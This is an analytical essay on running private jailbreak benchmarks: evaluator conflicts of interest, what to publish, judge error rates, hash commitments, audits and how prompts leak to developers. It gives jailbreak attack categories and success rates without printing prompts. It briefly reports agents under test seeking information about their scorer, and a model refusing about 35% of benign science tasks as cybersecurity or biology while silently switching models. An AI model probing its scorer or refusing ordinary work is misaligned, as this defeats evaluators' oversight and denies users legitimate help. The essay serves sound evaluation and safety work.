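Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models on hidden tests. Bansal and Maini (2025) criticise this double role in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*. According to Truong and colleagues' summary of their argument, a company that writes both training data and test questions may use similar tasks in each, which would give its data customers an advantage even if they never see a test question. Scale's annotators can also introduce bias if they both help produce training data and judge model outputs, because they may prefer answers in the style they taught.

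An invented example shows how the first bias would work in a jailbreak test. Two systems each give violating responses to 15% of unfamiliar attack prompts. The developer of one of them bought safety training data from the evaluator, and 40% of the hidden prompts closely resemble that data. On those prompts its violation rate is only 5%. Its overall score is

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15% = 11%,

compared with 15% for its competitor. The customer appears to have safer technology, although nobody leaked a prompt or broke a rule.

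Scale has some defences. Truong and colleagues report that it uses subject experts to design and review each test set, explains its methods publicly and has planned outside review. It also blocks models that may have seen the prompts through earlier queries. This addresses exposure, but not a resemblance between the test and the training data. To address that, Scale would need to separate the two businesses, with different writers and different instructions, and tell readers which ranked developers are customers.

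Ownership has since also become a problem. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a 49% stake in Scale and hired its chief executive. Even if Scale still scores every model fairly, a rival developer would have good reason to refuse to send Scale an unreleased model, and a reader who sees Meta near the top of a Scale leaderboard can't rule out favouritism.

A non-profit can have the same problem when a developer pays for the test. Epoch AI, a research group, announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had supported the project. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about OpenAI's support.

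According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025), OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the great majority of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to use them for training. Epoch staff said that their contract had prevented them from revealing the partnership until around the o3 announcement, and that they should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

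Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. But readers in December did not know that OpenAI owned them, which undermined the comparison between o3 and its rivals. A written promise would have been better than a verbal one, though outsiders would have struggled to verify either.

Epoch's remedy was a holdout of about 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. This makes some sense in mathematics, where a developer that has only the question still has to find the answer. It would be almost useless for jailbreaks, because a developer can train its model to refuse a prompt without having a solution. A jailbreak holdout therefore has to hide the prompts.

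The contract matters as much as the funding. A developer may be the only party willing to pay for an expensive test, and taking the money doesn't have to ruin the test. But the evaluator has to own the prompts, disclose the funding from the first day and be free to publish without the funder's permission. If the funder won't agree to those terms, the evaluator should turn the money down.

### A consortium of the companies under test

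MLCommons gets its money from many organisations, which also spreads influence over it among them. *Our Members* calls the consortium "community-funded" and counts more than 125 members, including technology companies, universities and individual researchers. *Get Involved* mentions membership dues and initiation fees, with a separate category for large companies. Academics, individuals and small startups can join without paying. The consortium is a 501(c)(6) organisation, which under American tax law makes it a business league rather than a charity.

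Industry also takes part in the technical work. MLCommons lists a director of technical standards at the chip company Qualcomm as a board member, and he co-wrote the jailbreak benchmark. His co-authors include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which all release AI models.

In *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons addresses conflicts of interest by saying that its directors have a legal duty to serve its mission, its working groups define the tests through an open process, and several outside suppliers write the prompts. It acknowledges that any test may favour one system over another, and says there is "little to no long-term incentive to 'cheat' the benchmark". That claim is hard to reconcile with its decision to hide the official prompts and the judge from developers.

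The better defence of a consortium is that its members compete. If a test favoured Microsoft, Google's representatives would have good reason to complain. But rivalry doesn't protect against a test that is too easy for everyone, because all the companies would benefit from it. Relative grades could make such leniency hard to see. On AILuminate, a system earns "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as a reference system. If the prompts were all gentler, both numbers would fall and many grades would stay the same. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold of less than 0.1% violating responses.

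A developer could also gain from the choice of which systems to test. For the first version of AILuminate, MLCommons picked the vendors of greatest public interest and worked with them to choose the models. It also offered sponsors the option to appear in the public results. The option didn't improve anyone's grade, but a sponsor that expects to do well is more likely to accept, so the published table may have made sponsors look better than a table of all comparable systems would have.

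MLCommons has since adopted a policy on which systems it will include. The policy is meant to balance timely testing against giving developers notice and a practice test. Notice is fair to developers because they can point out that the evaluator has chosen an outdated version or set it up wrongly. But it also gives them time to tune a system for the test. An evaluator could address such tuning by retesting the ordinary public version a few weeks later with fresh prompts.

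For the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, a provider could refuse publication only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking. None of the eight systems had such terms, and all had public weights. Companies that sell closed models write their own terms of use, so this exception could matter much more when MLCommons starts testing them.

Despite these conflicts, MLCommons has publicly committed to a rotating private set. Its official AILuminate test has 12,000 hidden prompts per language, with more in reserve. In April 2026, it announced a plan to retire prompts when measurements show they no longer distinguish between systems, and to record who wrote each prompt and why. It is building the first parts of the system this year. MLCommons also promised to update the jailbreak benchmark regularly after version 1.0 to cover new techniques.

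### Non-profit evaluators

Non-profits without developer members can speak more bluntly. Timm and colleagues named the models that did badly and estimated that an attacker with FAR.AI's tools could find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They didn't need a developer's invitation to do this, and they plan to update the leaderboard as developers release new models.

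FAR.AI showed the companies an unredacted version before publication so that they could correct factual errors and improve their security. It offers the same version on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. This is a responsible way to handle a dangerous weakness, but it conflicts with keeping a private test set. Timm and colleagues themselves expect developers to patch attacks that circulate widely, so the attacks in the unredacted report will probably be much weaker by the next edition.

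Any holder of a jailbreak set that tells the developer about a successful attack lets the developer fix the weakness, but the prompt then loses its value as a test. If the holder says nothing, users remain exposed to an attack that somebody else may find. FAR.AI can be generous with disclosures because its components can produce more than 100 million combinations, and it can easily draw another thousand. A holder with a few hundred handwritten prompts loses much more of its set with each disclosure. It could describe the general weakness at once and release the exact prompts when it retires them, except when an attack is so dangerous that the developer needs the details immediately.

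Non-profit status alone is weak evidence of independence, as Epoch's experience shows. Readers can judge independence better by checking who pays for the particular test, whether the evaluator also sells advice to the companies it ranks, and how much of its income it would lose if it displeased one developer.

### Keeping the prompts safe

An impartial holder can still leak the prompts. MLCommons has several rules to prevent this. Its suppliers wrote the AILuminate prompts under strict non-disclosure terms, and it did not share them broadly with members of its working groups. After an official test, the developer gets a grade report but no log of individual prompts. MLCommons doesn't share the judge's training data with anyone, including members.

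MLCommons needs many more prompt writers for its rotation plan. Staff and hired specialists write the prompts now, and MLCommons intends to add volunteers from member organisations and authenticated members of the public. It wants more variety in style, vocabulary and culture, which would improve the test, but some of the volunteers may work for companies that MLCommons tests.

The number of writers may matter less than how much each of them can see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every person with access has a 1% chance of leaking what they know in a given year, independently of the others. If ten people can read the whole set, the chance of losing all of it is

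1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 9.6%.

If 100 people each write and see a different 1% of the set, the chance of at least one leak is much higher, about 63%. But the expected loss is only 1% of the prompts, and the holder can replace them. This arrangement is safer as long as very few people can open the complete file and writers employed by a tested developer don't review anyone else's work.

Outside checks of the set need similar limits. One member organisation has reviewed the code that generates the MLCommons jailbreak attacks, and Maple and colleagues say that authorised auditors can examine the underlying records under controlled conditions. These checks are valuable, but an auditor who works for an AI developer shouldn't see prompts that the evaluator still plans to use.

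The tested systems may also look for information about the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had sought information about how their scorer worked. This is a good reason to keep prompts and scoring code off any network that a tested system can reach.

### What rules and pledges ask for

Outside evaluation is becoming a normal expectation, but rules that require it don't necessarily require secret tests. For example, developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to use qualified independent evaluators for their most capable models. They can skip this if a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. Under the code, evaluators should have relevant expertise and handle information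 securely, but they don't have to use prompts that the developer has never seen.

American commitments in September 2026 were voluntary. The heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that, according to the Associated Press and Forbes, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might check only that a company followed its own procedures, and could do so without writing any prompts. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic had committed earlier that month to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to do the same.

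Embedded evaluators could see unreleased models and internal results that an outside tester would miss, but they are less suited to running a private set. Running secret prompts on the developer's computers exposes them, whatever the terms of the pledge. An evaluator who works beside the developer's staff for months may also find it harder to publish a damaging result about them. To secure undisclosed tests, a rule would have to require them explicitly, specify who may see the prompts, and protect the evaluator's right to publish.

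### Dividing the work

Different organisations can write the prompts, store them, run the test and announce the result. The August 2026 pilot with Google, which used AILuminate prompts that nobody had sent to a model before, divided these jobs among different organisations.

| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Defining the hazards and what counts as a violation | MLCommons working groups, including people from AVERI |
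| Writing the prompts | Outside suppliers under non-disclosure terms |
| Encrypting the prompts, decrypting the outputs and scoring them | AVERI |
| Supplying the model and the cloud computers | Google |

Dividing the work this way is better than leaving it all to one body. AVERI could not quietly redefine a violation after seeing the results, and MLCommons's corporate members did not handle the prompts or score the outputs. The pilot ran in a secure enclave, which was meant to stop Google from reading the prompts while its model answered them. Isaac, Messing and Lum present this in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) as an improvement on the contracts and no-logging promises that they say have long kept outside tests confidential. Trask and colleagues reply, in effect, that such promises can fail by accident as well as through bad faith.

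The separation was incomplete, though. Google supplied the tested model, the cloud service and the service that verified the enclave, and AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code. Google employs many of the people who wrote the technical report. AVERI and MLCommons aren't entirely separate either, since one researcher lists both as affiliations on the jailbreak benchmark paper. None of this suggests misconduct, but readers should check who employs and pays each party before counting it as independent.

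For a test whose scores will inform the public, a government institute is probably the best owner, provided a law or published rule protects its right to release bad results. It has no product to sell and could eventually compel access. Where ministers can suppress or select the findings, a non-profit with no developer funding is safer. A consortium is well placed to supply the written standard, the writers and the agreements with providers, but its members should not control the live prompts or decide which scores are published. A company that sells training data or models to the firms it ranks should hold the set only if no better candidate is available.

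The evaluator should settle the awkward terms before the first test. It should own the prompts, name its funders and fix the publication date in advance. Developers should have a short period to correct factual errors but no veto over publication. If a developer refuses to take part, the evaluator should be free to say so.

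## Deciding what to publish and how outsiders can check it

An evaluator that keeps its prompts secret can still publish much about its test, including its definitions of harm, its scoring rules and its judge's error rates. Most of this helps readers without compromising the test. Some of it could also help a developer raise its score without making its system safer, so the evaluator has to decide which details to withhold.

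### Separating content from design

Truong and colleagues would hide a test's content and publish its design. The content includes the prompts, the answer key, and the formula that combines many results into one score.

The College Board keeps the live questions for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, secret, but it publishes the exam's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Outsiders can therefore assess the exam without seeing those questions. The equivalent for a jailbreak test would be definitions of each harm, a list of attack categories, the rules for what counts as a violation, and evidence that systems with good scores also hold out longer against skilled attackers. That evidence is the hardest of these to supply and probably the most useful.

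Scoring is hard to classify as either private content or public design. Truong and colleagues list the scoring rule and the formula as content, but their case for open design includes publishing the scoring criteria. They want to hide the formula partly because of what happened with Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Its ranking formula was public and fixed, which gave developers an incentive to optimise for the site's rankings instead of general quality.

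A jailbreak score is usually a plain percentage, so hiding the formula would achieve little. It is more useful to hide the automated judge, as MLCommons does for AILuminate, and publish the written standard a human judge would follow.

### What the economic models assume

The economic case for secrecy depends on how developers respond to a test. In Braverman and Garg's (2020) model, as Truong and colleagues describe it, an evaluator wants accurate classifications and treats whatever test-takers spend on changing their results as a cost. The best classification rule then has to include some randomness. A hidden test set with changing prompts adds randomness because the same model can get a different score each time. But if a developer responds by making its model harder to jailbreak, that spending is useful, and an evaluator should want more of it.

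Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study an evaluator that measures several things and conceals how much each one counts, announcing only that it will choose at random between two sets of weights. They show that this can beat the best open scheme if the test-taker dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does.

A hypothetical example shows why risk aversion matters. A developer can cut violations by 10 points in total, split however it likes between weapons and fraud. If it knows that weapons make up 80% of the score and fraud 20%, it will work only on weapons, which improves its score by 8 points, compared with 5 for an even split. If the evaluator instead tosses a coin to decide which hazard gets the 80%, working on only one hazard gains either 8 points or 2, while an even split always gains 5. Both strategies average 5 points, so only a developer that dislikes risk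 has a reason to work on both hazards.

An evaluator can also leave a rule unsettled. Bernheim and Whinston (1998) find that when some aspects of performance cannot be verified, it is often best to leave other aspects unspecified, even verifiable ones. An evaluator might announce safety grades without deciding what earns an A. Truong and colleagues point out that this differs from fixing a threshold and hiding it. The difference matters to readers too, because an evaluator that hasn't fixed its threshold can choose it after seeing the results.

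In other models, hiding a rule has drawbacks. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) show that it can make classifications less accurate, particularly when the evaluator doesn't know what test-takers think the rule is. In a model by Bechavod and colleagues (2022), test-takers pool what they have learned to infer a hidden rule, and those in better-informed groups gain more. Developers that sit together on a consortium's working groups might have a similar advantage over other developers.

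All of these models, as Truong and colleagues present them, include an evaluator and the parties it tests, but nobody who needs to check the evaluator. They give decent support for hiding prompts from developers, but very little guidance on how much to withhold from everyone else.

### The case for open prompts

Chao and colleagues built JailbreakBench because they found much of the research on jailbreaks impossible to reproduce. Researchers had withheld their prompts or code, or had tested commercial systems that kept changing, and a website that collected users' jailbreaks had gone offline. A public archive lets anyone send the same prompts to the same open model, turn off the randomness in its replies, and compare the results.

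Readers of an open set can also find its mistakes. Chao and colleagues report that many earlier datasets contained duplicates or requests that no model could fulfil. They made sure that each of their 100 requests was distinct and that a text reply could satisfy it. In a private set, a duplicate would count the same weakness twice without any outsider noticing.

They also published their judge and 300 labelled examples. On those examples, the judge wrongly flagged 11.6% of the acceptable responses and missed 5.5% of the jailbreaks. Publishing the judge let others test it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* ran the judging method on a different underlying model and compared it with five other methods. It came last on one of two human-labelled sets when scored on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. A hidden judge could be just as weak without outsiders finding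 out.

Open material also gets reused. Within two months of JailbreakBench's first release, other researchers, including the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5, had used its prompts, harmful requests or instructions for the judge.

One objection to publishing attacks is that it helps criminals. Chao and colleagues reply that most attack code is already public and that people can find most of the harmful information with a search engine. They also showed their results to leading AI companies before publishing. This is a fair defence of publishing an archive of known attacks on ordinary topics, but it would be much weaker for a new attack that reliably extracts help with weapons.

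Their own results also show how a published attack can become less useful as a test. One popular handwritten template worked on 90% of the requests against the open model Vicuna and on none of them against two OpenAI models. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched the template because it was so well known. That was good for OpenAI's users, but testing with it no longer revealed much about how those models would handle other attacks.

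Evaluators can compromise by publishing part of the set. Scale AI's *Fortress* has more than 1,010 expert-written attack prompts, of which 500 are public, and pairs each one with a harmless prompt to catch systems that refuse too much. Outsiders can read the public prompts and judge how well they are written, but they can extend that judgement to the private ones only if the evaluator chose at random which prompts to release.

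### What MLCommons publishes

MLCommons went through these decisions item by item for version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark. The test covers single text messages, with no images, tools or follow-up questions.

Maple and colleagues describe how they built their test set in enough detail for a reader to criticise it. They began with about 12,000 prompts from AILuminate's practice set and ran them on twelve systems. They kept prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two systems, ranked these by how many systems had answered safely, and took the top 75 for each hazard. Two reviewers then chose 24 of the 75, favouring short, clear requests that would be easy to disguise. For the attacks, the team tried different settings on about 15 separate prompts and three models, and kept the ones that worked best.

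The overall violation rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but results varied widely by type of harm, attack and system. The rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons, but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. Role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for encoding tricks, direct commands to ignore the rules and small changes to the text. The three smaller systems got worse by about 21 points on average, so the five larger ones must have averaged roughly no change.

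The table sets out what MLCommons released and why.

| Item | Who can see it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard definitions, attack categories, scoring rubric, violation rules | Everyone | Scientific scrutiny |
| Overall grade and change under attack for each named system | Everyone | Comparison between systems; no licence forbade it |
| Results by hazard and by attack category, pooled across systems | Everyone | Scrutiny without much help to attackers |
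| The same results for each system separately | Authorised reviewers | No margin of error yet that includes the judge's mistakes |
| Attack prompts, templates, code, names of the attacks, which attack went with which seed | Authorised reviewers | Misuse, and developers preparing for the test |
| The judge's stages and error rates | Everyone | Scrutiny |
| The judge's models, instructions and thresholds | Authorised reviewers | Developers could tune systems to the judge |
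| Responses, human labels, scoring records | Authorised reviewers | Evidence for audits and disputes |

The seeds come from a set of practice prompts that is partly public. MLCommons released 1,200 of the prompts under a free licence and offers the rest on request, but it discourages developers from training on them.

MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged each item by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. Maple and colleagues expect never to publish results for individual systems on indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons applied the same scrutiny to results on child sexual exploitation, but child-safety experts said that results for each system would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons therefore expects to release these once it can attach margins of error.

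That condition is sensible, but MLCommons applies it unevenly. It withholds detailed results because it can't yet estimate how much the judge's errors might have shifted them, but it published overall results by name that came from the same judge. Each overall result is based on more responses, which reduces random error but not the judge's systematic errors.

Outsiders can partly check the published figures. Each hazard has 24 seeds and eight systems, so each baseline rate comes from 192 responses. All eleven rates convert to whole numbers of responses, which total 234 out of 2,112, or 11.08%, and this matches the headline figure. Some of the counts are small, such as the three responses behind the violent-crime baseline of 1.56%.

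An outsider can also calculate how much the overall rate could have changed if MLCommons had kept the attack it dropped because the judge couldn't score it. If all twelve attacks carried equal weight, the rate with that attack included would have been between 17.1%, if it never worked, and 25.4%, if it always did.

Maple and colleagues disclosed an error that outsiders could not have seen. They had meant to exclude any model that helped to create the attacks, but one of the eight models they tested was a version of Qwen 2.5 that had written the prompts for one attack. They calculate that dropping this attack would lower Qwen's violation rate by at most (1 − R)/10, where R is its rate under attack. This is correct, because if the attack had succeeded every time, the other ten attacks would average (11R − 1)/10, which is lower than R by that amount. But Qwen was also one of the three models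 the team used to choose the settings for every attack, and the limit doesn't cover any unfairness from that.

### Checking the judge from outside

Outsiders can make a more serious check using the published error rates. Maple and colleagues report that, compared with human labels, their judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of violating ones. If those rates held across the whole benchmark, the judge would have flagged about 37.9% of the responses even if no system had produced a violation. It actually flagged 18.65%, and every rate that MLCommons published for a hazard or attack category, pooled across systems, is below 37.9%.

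The standard correction for an imperfect test, which epidemiologists use for medical screening, gives an absurd answer. Write p for the true violation rate, s for the share of violations that the judge catches and f for the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The share that it flags in total is

$$F = sp + f(1-p)$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$p = \frac{F - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.1865 - 0.379}{0.836 - 0.379} \approx -0.42$$

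A violation rate of minus 42% is impossible, so the two error rates can't both apply to the benchmark's responses. The false-flag rate is almost certainly the one that changed. If it had stayed at 37.9%, more than half of the responses would have to be violations, and the judge would have to have missed at least 81% of them.

This shows that outsiders can't use the published error rates to correct the headline figure, not that the figure is wrong. Each row of the next table uses invented error rates that would produce exactly the 18.65% that MLCommons reported.

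| Safe responses wrongly flagged | Violations missed | True violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.4% | 22.3% |
| 5% | 16.4% | 17.4% |
| 15% | 16.4% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 50% | 30.3% |

The rise in violations under attack is uncertain for the same reason. Maple and colleagues say that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge than responses to plain requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge wrongly flagged 2% of safe responses to plain requests and 10% of safe responses to attacks, and missed 16.4% of violations in both cases. The true violation rates would then be 11.1% for plain requests and 11.8% for attacks, a rise of less than one percentage point instead of 7.57.

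The judge behaved quite differently on at least some plain requests. It flagged only three of the 192 responses about violent crime, so its false-flag rate there was at most about 1.6%, unless it also missed a great many violations.

The most likely explanation is that the labelled sample was unlike the benchmark. Its 859 responses came from 15 seeds, ten attacks and twelve systems, and it left out two attacks that MLCommons added later. Maple and colleagues found that the labels depended more on which system wrote the response than on who labelled it, so a different mix of systems could easily change the error rates.

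*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* offers some evidence against relying on the explanation that the sample contained fewer refusals, which are easy to judge. Its best judge wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks in a set with refusals and 3.9% in a set without them, though the two sets also differed in their models and attacks.

The figure may also have been misreported. If 37.9% were the share of flags that were wrong, rather than the share of safe responses that the judge flagged, the contradiction would disappear and the true rate would be about 14%. But Maple and colleagues define the figure in words as a share of safe responses, and nothing they have published suggests that they confused the two.

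They do warn readers not to treat the absolute rates as precise, but say the judge was stable enough to rank systems against one another. The rankings are reliable only if the judge makes similar mistakes on every system. A system that writes long stories in reply to role-play could easily be falsely flagged more often than one that refuses in a sentence. MLCommons called the error rates in version 0.5 "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions", and the rates in version 1.0 are still above its target.

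The records MLCommons withholds could settle most of this. The counts behind the two error rates, broken down by system, attack and type of response, would show whether the mix explains the contradiction. Better still, MLCommons could have people label two random samples of the benchmark's own responses, one from those the judge flagged and one from those it passed.

In an invented example, people label 400 of each and find that 70% of the flagged responses and 4% of the others are real violations. The true rate is then

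0.1865 × 70% + 0.8135 × 4% ≈ 16.3%,

with a margin of about 1.8 points if the responses are independent. The estimate doesn't depend on error rates from any other sample, and MLCommons could publish all of these numbers without revealing a word of a prompt.

### Rerunning, auditing and replicating

People often say that someone has "reproduced" a result without saying what that person did. Rerunning a test means sending the same prompts to the same systems and scoring the responses in the same way. This can catch mistakes in running the test or adding up the results, but not flaws in the prompts, because the rerun uses the same ones.

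Auditing means inspecting the records of a completed test. An auditor can check whether the evaluator did what it said it did, and disagree with individual verdicts, without running any prompts on a model.

Replicating a result means writing new prompts to the same design and checking whether the conclusion still holds. Only a replication can show that the result doesn't depend on one particular set of prompts, which is usually the important question for a buyer. But when a replication disagrees with the original, it can be very hard to say why.

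Both of the main benchmarks here had trouble reproducing earlier results. Chao and colleagues tested an automated attack and got lower success rates than earlier work had reported, which they attribute mostly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Maple and colleagues had the same trouble with some of their attacks. They point out that studies define success differently. Some count any response that isn't a refusal, while others require one that achieves the harmful aim. Attacks tuned to one model may also work poorly on others.

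Outsiders can rerun, audit and replicate a test if its test set is open. With a private set, they can't rerun the test, and they can audit or replicate it only if the evaluator helps them or publishes the design in enough detail.

### Publishing a hash first and the prompts later

An evaluator can postpone the rerun by using a hash, a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file or construct a second file that matches it. The evaluator can therefore commit itself to a set of prompts without showing them:

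1. It finishes the set and attaches a long random number to each prompt.
2. It computes a hash from each prompt together with its number, and publishes all the hashes on a dated public record before testing any system.
3. After the test it publishes the scores, along with further hashes that cover the responses and the judge's verdicts.
4. When it retires a prompt, it releases the prompt, the random number and the records of that prompt's results.
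5. Anyone can recompute the hashes and see whether they match.

The secret random number in each hash prevents guessing. The MLCommons benchmark took its seeds from its practice set and its attacks from known techniques, so without the random numbers a developer could generate millions of plausible combinations, compute their hashes and look for matches. With them, even a correct guess would produce a different hash.

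Separate hashes also let the evaluator release some prompts and hold back others. The released prompts should be chosen by outsiders or by public lottery, because the evaluator would naturally choose its best work.

A match proves that the prompt existed on the recorded date and hasn't changed since, but not that the evaluator sent it to the system. For models with public weights, outsiders can test this by sending the released prompts and comparing the replies with the recorded ones. If 5% of the recorded responses were false, checking 60 at random would turn up at least one about 95% of the time. The comparison works only if the evaluator turned off the randomness in the model's replies, and even then small differences in hardware can alter a reply. For a closed model that has since changed, the comparison may be impossible.

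A dishonest evaluator could also prepare ten test sets, publish a hash of each, and later reveal only the one that gave the result it wanted. Numbering the hashes in a public register and accounting for every one would prevent that. Hashes can't show that the prompts were good, or that a favoured developer didn't see them before the test.

The final release may also give attackers jailbreaks that still work. The evaluator can show the most dangerous prompts only to auditors, but the public then has to trust the auditors about the prompts that matter most. The release also comes late, so confirming that a score was genuine does little for customers who have already chosen a system.

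Maple and colleagues list timestamped submissions as one way to support checking, but they don't describe publishing hashes for version 1.0. MLCommons could start publishing hashes with the next version, and it would take almost no extra work.

### Letting auditors see the records

MLCommons relies mainly on authorised review. According to Maple and colleagues, it keeps the test settings, timestamps, prompts, responses, human labels and scoring records for this purpose. The member organisation that reviewed the attack code could find attacks that don't work as intended, but reviewing that code can't explain the judge's error rates.

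A fuller audit would first check that the records are complete and match any published hashes. The auditor would then draw a random sample of responses and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts, as in the calculation above. These labels need care. In MLCommons's sample, nine reviewers labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on whether each was a violation (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but each of the other 819 had only one labeller.

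An auditor can use the published rubric to see where to expect disagreement. Reviewers score each response from 0 to 2 for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 for how much practical help it gives. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. The nine reviewers agreed much less on these two scores (0.54 and 0.63) than on the final verdict. Two people can therefore reach the same verdict from different scores, and they might disagree if MLCommons changed the rule for combining them.

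Next the auditor would recompute the published figures from the raw verdicts and check a sample of the attack prompts for duplicates and for disguises that garble the request. The auditor should be free to publish its findings without the evaluator's approval, and should say how many records it examined and who paid for the work.

An auditor sees only the records the evaluator kept. If the evaluator ran the test twice and deleted the less convenient run, the remaining records might look complete. Providers' usage logs could reveal the missing run, but an evaluator can run models with public weights on its own computers, where the provider has no logs. Each audit also gives more people access to the prompts. The public can't check the auditor's work either, so it has to decide whether the auditor deserves more trust than the evaluator.

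### Building a second set from the public design

A second evaluator can check the results without seeing the secret material. Using the published definitions, attack categories and scoring rubric, it writes its own seeds, picks its own attacks from each category, and tests the same versions of the same systems. If both evaluators find that one system resists attacks far better than another, a buyer can be much more confident that the difference isn't due to one particular set of prompts.

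Enough of the MLCommons design is public for a second team to make a good attempt at replicating it, but not to copy it closely. The team would know the eight attack categories but not which attacks MLCommons chose from them, and it would have to build its own judge. It would need that judge from the start, because MLCommons used one to select the seeds. Some prompts could have passed the screening because their safe answers tend to confuse the MLCommons judge, and a different judge would let different prompts through.

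Even close agreement between the two headline scores can be misleading. In this invented example, each evaluator lets the other's judge score its responses:

| | Evaluator A's judge | Evaluator B's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to A's prompts | 18% | 12% |
| Responses to B's prompts | 24% | 17% |

Two evaluators can publish similar jailbreak rates because differences between their tests cancel out. For example, evaluator A might report 18% and evaluator B 17%, although B's prompts are harder for the model to resist, which raises its rate by five or six points, and B's judge flags fewer responses, which lowers it by about the same amount. The evaluators can detect this by exchanging responses and scoring them with their own judges, but a response may repeat parts of the prompt, so each would have to trust the other with some of its private material.

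Two evaluators can also be wrong in the same way. If both take their attacks from the same published papers, a system trained on those papers will do well on both sets and may still be vulnerable to new attacks. Replication also can't show that the first evaluator was honest, since a made-up score could turn out to be about right.

The two teams should test a closed system at nearly the same time, because its provider may change the model or filters within weeks. A difference between the two scores might then reflect only the update. A second team can repeat a test on an open model years later, since public weights stay the same.

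## Querying closed models without giving the prompts away

Truong and colleagues point out that testing a closed system exposes the questions far more than a human exam does. A student taking the SAT can remember only a few questions afterward. Evaluators usually reach a closed model through an API, so the provider receives the full text of every test item they send. Evaluators can reduce this exposure in several ways, but the safest ones don't always test the product that customers use.

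### From the evaluator to the training data

An encrypted connection hides a prompt from eavesdroppers on the way, but the developer's server has to decrypt it before the model can answer. After that, copies can end up in four places:

1. The server may write the prompt and the reply to a request log, which engineers use to trace faults.
2. Automated monitors may scan the traffic for misuse and save whatever they flag.
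3. Staff investigating a flagged account may read the prompt and copy it into a case file.
4. The developer may use stored prompts to train the model or the filters in front of it.

If the evaluator reaches the model through a cloud platform, the platform's owner may also keep logs. Deleting the first log after a month doesn't necessarily delete later copies, so the evaluator needs to ask about every copy.

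Researchers have unintentionally exposed many test questions this way. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which Balloccu and colleagues found that 42% of the papers they reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, totaling about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. "Leaked" here means that the researchers sent the items through a service that didn't rule out using conversations to improve the models, whether or not OpenAI trained on them.

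A developer may train on test items by accident. Rajore and colleagues note that model owners can find it hard to recognise benchmark data and filter it out. Secrecy makes this harder, because a developer can't search its logs for test prompts that nobody has disclosed to it. The evaluator could mark its prompts with a canary string, but the string would also reveal to the system that it was being tested.

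### Why jailbreaks attract more attention

Developers build misuse monitors to detect jailbreaks, so a jailbreak prompt is more likely to be flagged than a mathematics question, which looks like ordinary traffic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor flags 60% of attack prompts and 0.1% of mathematics questions. If an evaluator sends 1,000 of each, the monitor will flag about 600 attack prompts and one mathematics question.

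The flagged prompts may well include the most valuable ones, the ones that work. A successful jailbreak produces a harmful reply, which a monitor that scans replies can catch even if the prompt got past every other safeguard. The developer then has good reason to study the attack and train against it, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

Test prompts tend to arrive in batches from one account, with the same few requests disguised in many ways. This makes them fairly easy to spot as a group, even on popular chatbots, where a few hundred prompts could otherwise get lost among real users' jailbreak attempts. MLCommons plans to use "whitelisted channels", which would let the provider know exactly which traffic was the test.

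Monitors can also react to harmless questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. It flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 in the middle of the task. The switch appeared in a separate log event and not in the reply, so an evaluator who read only the replies could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Prompts about weapons will almost certainly set off a monitor if ordinary science questions can.

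### When the terms change

Some business customers negotiate a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider promises not to keep their prompts and replies. A later change in the provider's policy can cancel this protection. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and replies on these models for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule applied on other companies' platforms as well as Anthropic's own. It overrode existing zero-retention agreements, and customers could not opt out.

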